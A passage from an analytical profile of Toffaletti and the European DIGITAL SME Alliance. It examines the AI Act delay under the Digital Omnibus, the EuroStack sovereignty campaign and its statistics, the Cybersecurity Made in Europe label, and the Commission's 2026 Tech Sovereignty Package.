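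A delay for SMEs alone would answer Reyna's objection better than it would answer Norwood's, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a small firm's software is no better off for the firm being small. It was still a possible compromise. Civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that a general extension could reopen the whole Act, and that they preferred targeted measures such as a temporary moratorium for SMEs. Toffaletti's op-ed took a similar position. The Alliance's *Joint Letter* to the Commission went further, asking for a delay until at least August 2027 as well as the six months.

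Delay also does little for firms whose main problem is the number of laws they have to follow. The white paper drew on 15 interviews and a workshop. The full study, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, concluded that the main obstacle was overlap between EU laws, not the AI Act itself. The bank N26, for example, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with a check it already had to make under German banking rules.

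The Alliance, one of the interviewees, gave the example of a firm that may need data on ethnicity or health to test a system for bias, even though data protection law restricts the use of such data. The researchers chose interviewees for their range of views, so the study cannot show how common each problem is, but it suggests that a later deadline would leave part of the Alliance's complaint unresolved.

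### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, four weeks after the op-ed, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to amend the Act. The proposal would link the start of the high-risk obligations to the availability of standards or other support. SMEunited wanted to keep such a link, according to Niestadt, while CCIA preferred fixed dates.

In May 2026, the negotiators agreed on fixed dates. The dates reported in Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026) were those CCIA had proposed. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July. It was published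 in the Official Journal later that month as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, shortly before the original deadline.

| | Toffaletti's request | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets more time | SMEs | All firms | All firms |
| Start for sensitive uses such as hiring | At least six months after standards, sandboxes and guidance are all working | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support is available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
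| Start for AI in regulated products | The same | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Toffaletti got a delay, but not his central condition, that the obligations wait for the standards. They will now start on the fixed dates even if the standards are still missing. The law only says that the Commission should have the necessary support in place in time. But his version had no final date, so repeated delays to the standards could have postponed the obligations for SMEs indefinitely.

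For sensitive uses, the new timetable does not guarantee the six months he asked for. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, four months before the obligations begin, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due a month later. A small firm in a country that waits until the deadline would have less than six months to test its system. For AI in regulated products, the obligations begin a year after the sandbox deadline.

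Some systems will remain exempt even after the obligations start on the new dates. A firm that lawfully puts a system on the market before then can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the obligations until it significantly changes the design. A later start therefore allows more systems to qualify for this exemption, which strengthens the consumer groups' objection.

SMEs can also use a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept, and all of them can now follow the simpler quality management rules that the Act had reserved for the smallest firms. The amendment lets more firms use sensitive data to detect bias, under strict safeguards, which partly answers the Alliance's complaint about conflicting laws. Machinery makers will mostly follow their own sector's safety law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that this will save a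 typical SME up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year, though medical device makers still face both sets of rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic. That seems fair about the missing standards, but the simpler paperwork seems more than cosmetic.

Neither Toffaletti nor the Alliance appears to have responded publicly to the final law. Their last clear reaction was to the proposal, in the Alliance's *Digital Omnibus* of November 2025, which quotes Grün. It welcomed the delay as one of several "small but meaningful steps" but warned that simpler rules alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

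## Why does he want Europe to build and buy its own technology?

The Alliance's warning about foreign technology is part of its campaign for EuroStack, a proposal for digital infrastructure under European control, from chips and cloud services to software and AI. Toffaletti contributed to two of the founding documents. According to these documents, Europe spent a decade regulating American technology companies while growing more dependent on them, and European suppliers will recover only if they find more customers at home, starting with governments. The Alliance's members would be among those suppliers, so Toffaletti has a professional as well as a political interest in the proposal.

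The name comes from India Stack, a set of public systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange on which Indian companies build other services. In an op-ed for the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, Toffaletti suggested working with India on a "Euro-India Stack".

### His part in EuroStack

The campaign grew out of a conference at the European Parliament on 24 September 2024. Its organisers included Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, and Francesca Bria, a specialist in digital policy. Toffaletti was an invited speaker, according to *Who We Are*, a history by Caffarra's group, the EuroStack Initiative.

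Caffarra and Bria then led separate efforts. Caffarra drafted a short pitch paper, *#EuroStack* (Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues, 2025), which was published on 10 January 2025 and lists Toffaletti as one of six contributors. A month later the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a much longer report, *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025). The report lists Toffaletti first among eleven "additional contributors", after the lead authors and ten contributing experts. Open Future's *EuroStack* (2025) also treats the two documents as separate.

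Sources disagree on whether this makes him a co-founder. In 2025 he applied to the EU's intellectual property office to register EuroStack as a trade mark, and Caffarra contested the application, arguing that the name was already in use. Euractiv called them both founders in its headline about the dispute. The EuroStack Initiative does not count him among the conference's organisers or its own "key actors", but it is not a neutral source. "Early contributor" is the safest description. "Co-founder" is defensible for the wider movement, though not for the foundation that Caffarra's group set up in October 2025.

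Berjon and colleagues described themselves as volunteers acting in a private capacity, with "no lobbying affiliation". That is hard to accept of Toffaletti, who was running a trade association whose members stood to gain from the proposal.

His name is not on either of the open letters that followed. Only organisations, including the Alliance, signed the first, the EuroStack Initiative's *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025), dated 14 March. The Alliance said in *European industry demands EuroStack to power EU competitiveness* that it had "supported issuing" the letter, and counted nearly 100 signatories. Some of these are linked to each other, including ECSO, three of the Alliance's own members (BITMi, Cluj IT and the Kharkiv IT Cluster) and Grün's software company.

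The second letter, the EuroStack Initiative's *European Digital Industry Ecosystem Calls for Deployment of the EuroStack* (2025), is dated 6 May and signed only "The EuroStack Industry Group". The group claims a broad consensus among the more than 200 organisations that had signed the first letter by then, but this does not prove that the Alliance approved the new text. Toffaletti is also not among the named drafters and contributors of the accompanying white paper by Caffarra, Fermigier and colleagues (2025).

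### Why buying comes before building

Berjon and colleagues argued that US companies control almost all of Europe's digital supply chain, from chips to app stores, and use that position to extract data and money. They also saw a security risk, because an American company that owns a data centre in Europe still holds the "kill switch", even if governments call the data centre sovereign because of its location. EU law regulates how these companies treat their customers, but it does not create alternative suppliers, and some of it costs local firms more than they can afford. Toffaletti makes a similar complaint about the AI Act.

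The campaign attributes the shortage of European alternatives mostly to a lack of customers. According to the May letter, the causes are a fragmented industry, a lack of common standards and public bodies that overlook European offers, not scarce or inferior products. A small cloud provider cannot pay to expand without large customers, and large customers avoid a provider that has not yet served anyone like them. A government contract could solve both problems by providing income and a reference.

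This is plausible, but the claim about quality comes from the companies that make the products. The pitch paper reports that European cloud providers' share of their home market has been falling towards single digits. Either neglect by public buyers or weaker products could cause this. The March letter also criticises Europe for putting research ahead of finished products, which is a supply problem.

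The campaign soon softened its demands. In January the pitch paper called for a formal requirement that both companies and public bodies get some of what they need from European suppliers. By March the proposed requirement covered only the public sector, and private companies would receive incentives instead.

### The two "80%" figures

Campaigners use the figure "over 80%" for two different things. In the May letter, it is the share of large European companies' cloud and software spending that goes to US providers. For this, the letter cites a report published by Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology.

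The Alliance uses a broader figure. In November 2025 it said, without giving a source, that Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services. Bria and colleagues had already used the number for "digital infrastructure and technologies". *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) applies it to services, infrastructure and intellectual property together. The figure probably comes from the Commission's 2023 report on its digital targets, which used very similar wording. If so, these three uses are not independent evidence that it is correct.

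The Cigref figure is more useful because it is clear what it measures, while the broader figure combines things with no obvious common unit, such as patents and servers. However, the Cigref figure does not show what public authorities buy, which is what the campaign mainly aims to change.

The Alliance has also misdescribed the Cigref report's other main number. The Alliance's *Debunking EuroStack Myths* calls more than €260 billion a year a "dependency tax" on European businesses. That sum appears to be roughly what Europe pays US companies for cloud services and software. Buyers get products for that money and would have to pay for replacements, so only part of it, at most, is a cost of dependence.

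### What the Alliance asked for in November 2025

The Alliance made its demands on 19 November 2025 in the statement in which it welcomed the Digital Omnibus. The statement quotes Grün, who had spoken at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin the day before, and does not mention Toffaletti.

It asked the EU to add a preference for European suppliers to its procurement directives, which were due for revision. The state would become an "anchor customer" whose orders would help young suppliers establish themselves.

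The Alliance also wanted support for firms that combine their products. For example, a town replacing an American office package with European software needs email, documents, video calls and storage that work together. Four small firms that each sell one of these can compete only if they connect their products and agree how to share the revenue. The Alliance thought a few large "EU champions" could be useful but did not expect Europe to succeed by imitating Big Tech. This view is in the interest of the small companies it represents.

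The last demand was for public digital infrastructure. The Alliance took up an idea from Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who had suggested combining the EU's digital identity wallet with a payment system. If enough people used it, other services such as messaging could run on top of it. Private companies would build these layers, and governments would make sure they served the public.

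The Alliance has begun to promote such products itself. Its *Unveiling EuroStack* (2025) announced webinars with companies such as Proton and NextCloud, and there is now a Tech Sovereignty Catalogue. Bria is on the jury of a related prize, according to the Alliance's *Tech Sovereignty Award*, so the Alliance has kept a link with her side of the movement.

### The cybersecurity label

Public buyers who want to prefer European products must be able to recognise them, and the "Cybersecurity Made in Europe" label is an early attempt to help. ECSO, where Toffaletti is a vice chair, presented it to the press in November 2020 as an "industry-driven marketing tool" (ECSO's *Cybersecurity Made in Europe* (2020)). His posts at ECSO connect him closely to the label, but the Alliance credits ECSO with creating it and does not describe him as leading the scheme.

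The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Cybersecurity Made in Europe* sets out the conditions. A company must:

- have its headquarters in Europe
- give reasonable assurance that no major owner or controller is from outside Europe
- have more than half of its cybersecurity research and staff in the EU, the UK or the other countries of the European Economic Area and EFTA
- declare that it meets basic security requirements drawn up by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency

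ECSO owns the scheme and authorises other associations, including the Alliance, to issue the label. An applicant sends its form and documents to one of them, and ECSO recommends a decision within 60 days. The Alliance charges €600 before tax for twelve months. Security Delta, a Dutch issuer, says that it or ECSO can withdraw the label from a company that no longer qualifies. Security Delta names ten holders and one firm, Modat, that is about to receive the label. The total for Europe is probably much higher, since associations in other countries also issue the label.

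The label is based on the company's own declaration, without a technical audit. It can help buyers find European suppliers, but it is weak evidence that their products are secure. The Alliance itself now wants mandatory outside audits for public cloud contracts.

### Objections and replies

Caffarra, in *Again*, paraphrases critics who expect duplicated investment and "worse products at higher prices". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance replies that European providers already offer competitive prices, but that bundles and opaque pricing hide this. It says the cost argument "frequently collapses" in like-for-like comparisons, but cites no such comparisons. A preference for European suppliers also matters most when the European bid would otherwise lose. If that bid is more expensive, taxpayers pay the difference, so the campaign would do better to argue that security is worth the higher price.

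Estimates of the total cost are not much help. A lobby group put it at more than €5 trillion, based on what six US companies have spent on research and infrastructure. The Alliance rejects that figure because nobody proposes to copy everything those companies built. It prefers the investment that Bria and colleagues proposed, €300 billion over ten years, but wrongly equates this with 1.6% of the EU's GDP every year. The correct share is less than 0.2%, or about €30 billion a year.

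The Alliance answers the charge of protectionism by saying that it wants more choice and would not ban foreign technology. More European suppliers could give more choice to buyers who now feel tied to one American company. But a rule that favours bidders because of who owns them is protectionist in the ordinary sense, even if there are good security reasons for it. As evidence of the danger of relying on foreign technology, the Alliance cites reports that Microsoft blocked the email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after US sanctions. Microsoft has said it never suspended its services to the court.

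The risk of US retaliation is a harder objection to answer. Fermigier (2025), a EuroStack campaigner, reports in *Fact from Fiction* that on 26 August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital regulations he considered discriminatory. Those threats were about regulation, but a law that steers public contracts away from US companies could easily provoke similar ones. Fermigier argues that such threats have force because Europe is dependent. That is a good reason to reduce the dependence, but it also means Europe would be most exposed in the early years. According to Bria and colleagues, Europe uses about 20% of the world's microchips and makes only 9%.

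Berjon and colleagues concede that earlier EU programmes for data and cloud services had "no impact on the ground". They blame slow approvals, small grants, projects that ended with a prototype and too much emphasis on training. They would judge future projects by sales and market share, which would be an improvement. Toffaletti contributed to their paper, but the Alliance takes part in EU-funded training projects of the kind the paper criticises.

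Some critics expect large European companies, especially telecoms operators, to gain the most. Airbus, Dassault Systèmes and the telecoms association Connect Europe signed the March letter. The Alliance answers that EuroStack would connect many providers through open interfaces, so small ones could supply parts of it. A preference for European suppliers does not guarantee small providers that role, because large European companies would qualify too.

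### The Tech Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission adopted part of this agenda. Its *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) announced two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, and strategies for open-source software and for AI in energy.

The cloud proposal comes closest to what the Alliance had asked for. It aims to triple the EU's computing capacity for cloud and AI within five to seven years and would let public buyers consider factors other than price. It also sets levels of sovereignty for cloud services, although member states would largely decide how much dependence on foreign providers is acceptable.

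The Alliance approved of the direction but found the measures too limited. Its *Tech Sovereignty Package*, which quotes neither Toffaletti nor Grün, warned that 27 governments could reach different conclusions about the same provider. The Alliance wanted a binding European preference as the standard condition for public contracts. It also wanted data kept in the EU and restrictions on providers under foreign control for all public cloud contracts, not only the security-sensitive ones. These restrictions go further than its earlier assurances that it did not want to close the market. It also proposed vouchers to help SMEs pay for European products.

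Three of the Parliament's political groups, the centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D and the Greens, also questioned the assessment system, according to Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from European Parliament groups to European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package*. By contrast, Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE, the Alliance's larger rival, called the cloud framework a good starting point for a common European standard on sovereignty and security, and was glad that it keeps markets open (*Tech Sovereignty Package can strengthen Europe but must encourage investment more*, 2026). The two associations should have time to press their cases, since the law firm Osborne Clarke thinks adoption is unlikely before the end of 2027 (*EU's technological sovereignty package sets new direction for the digital economy*, 2026).
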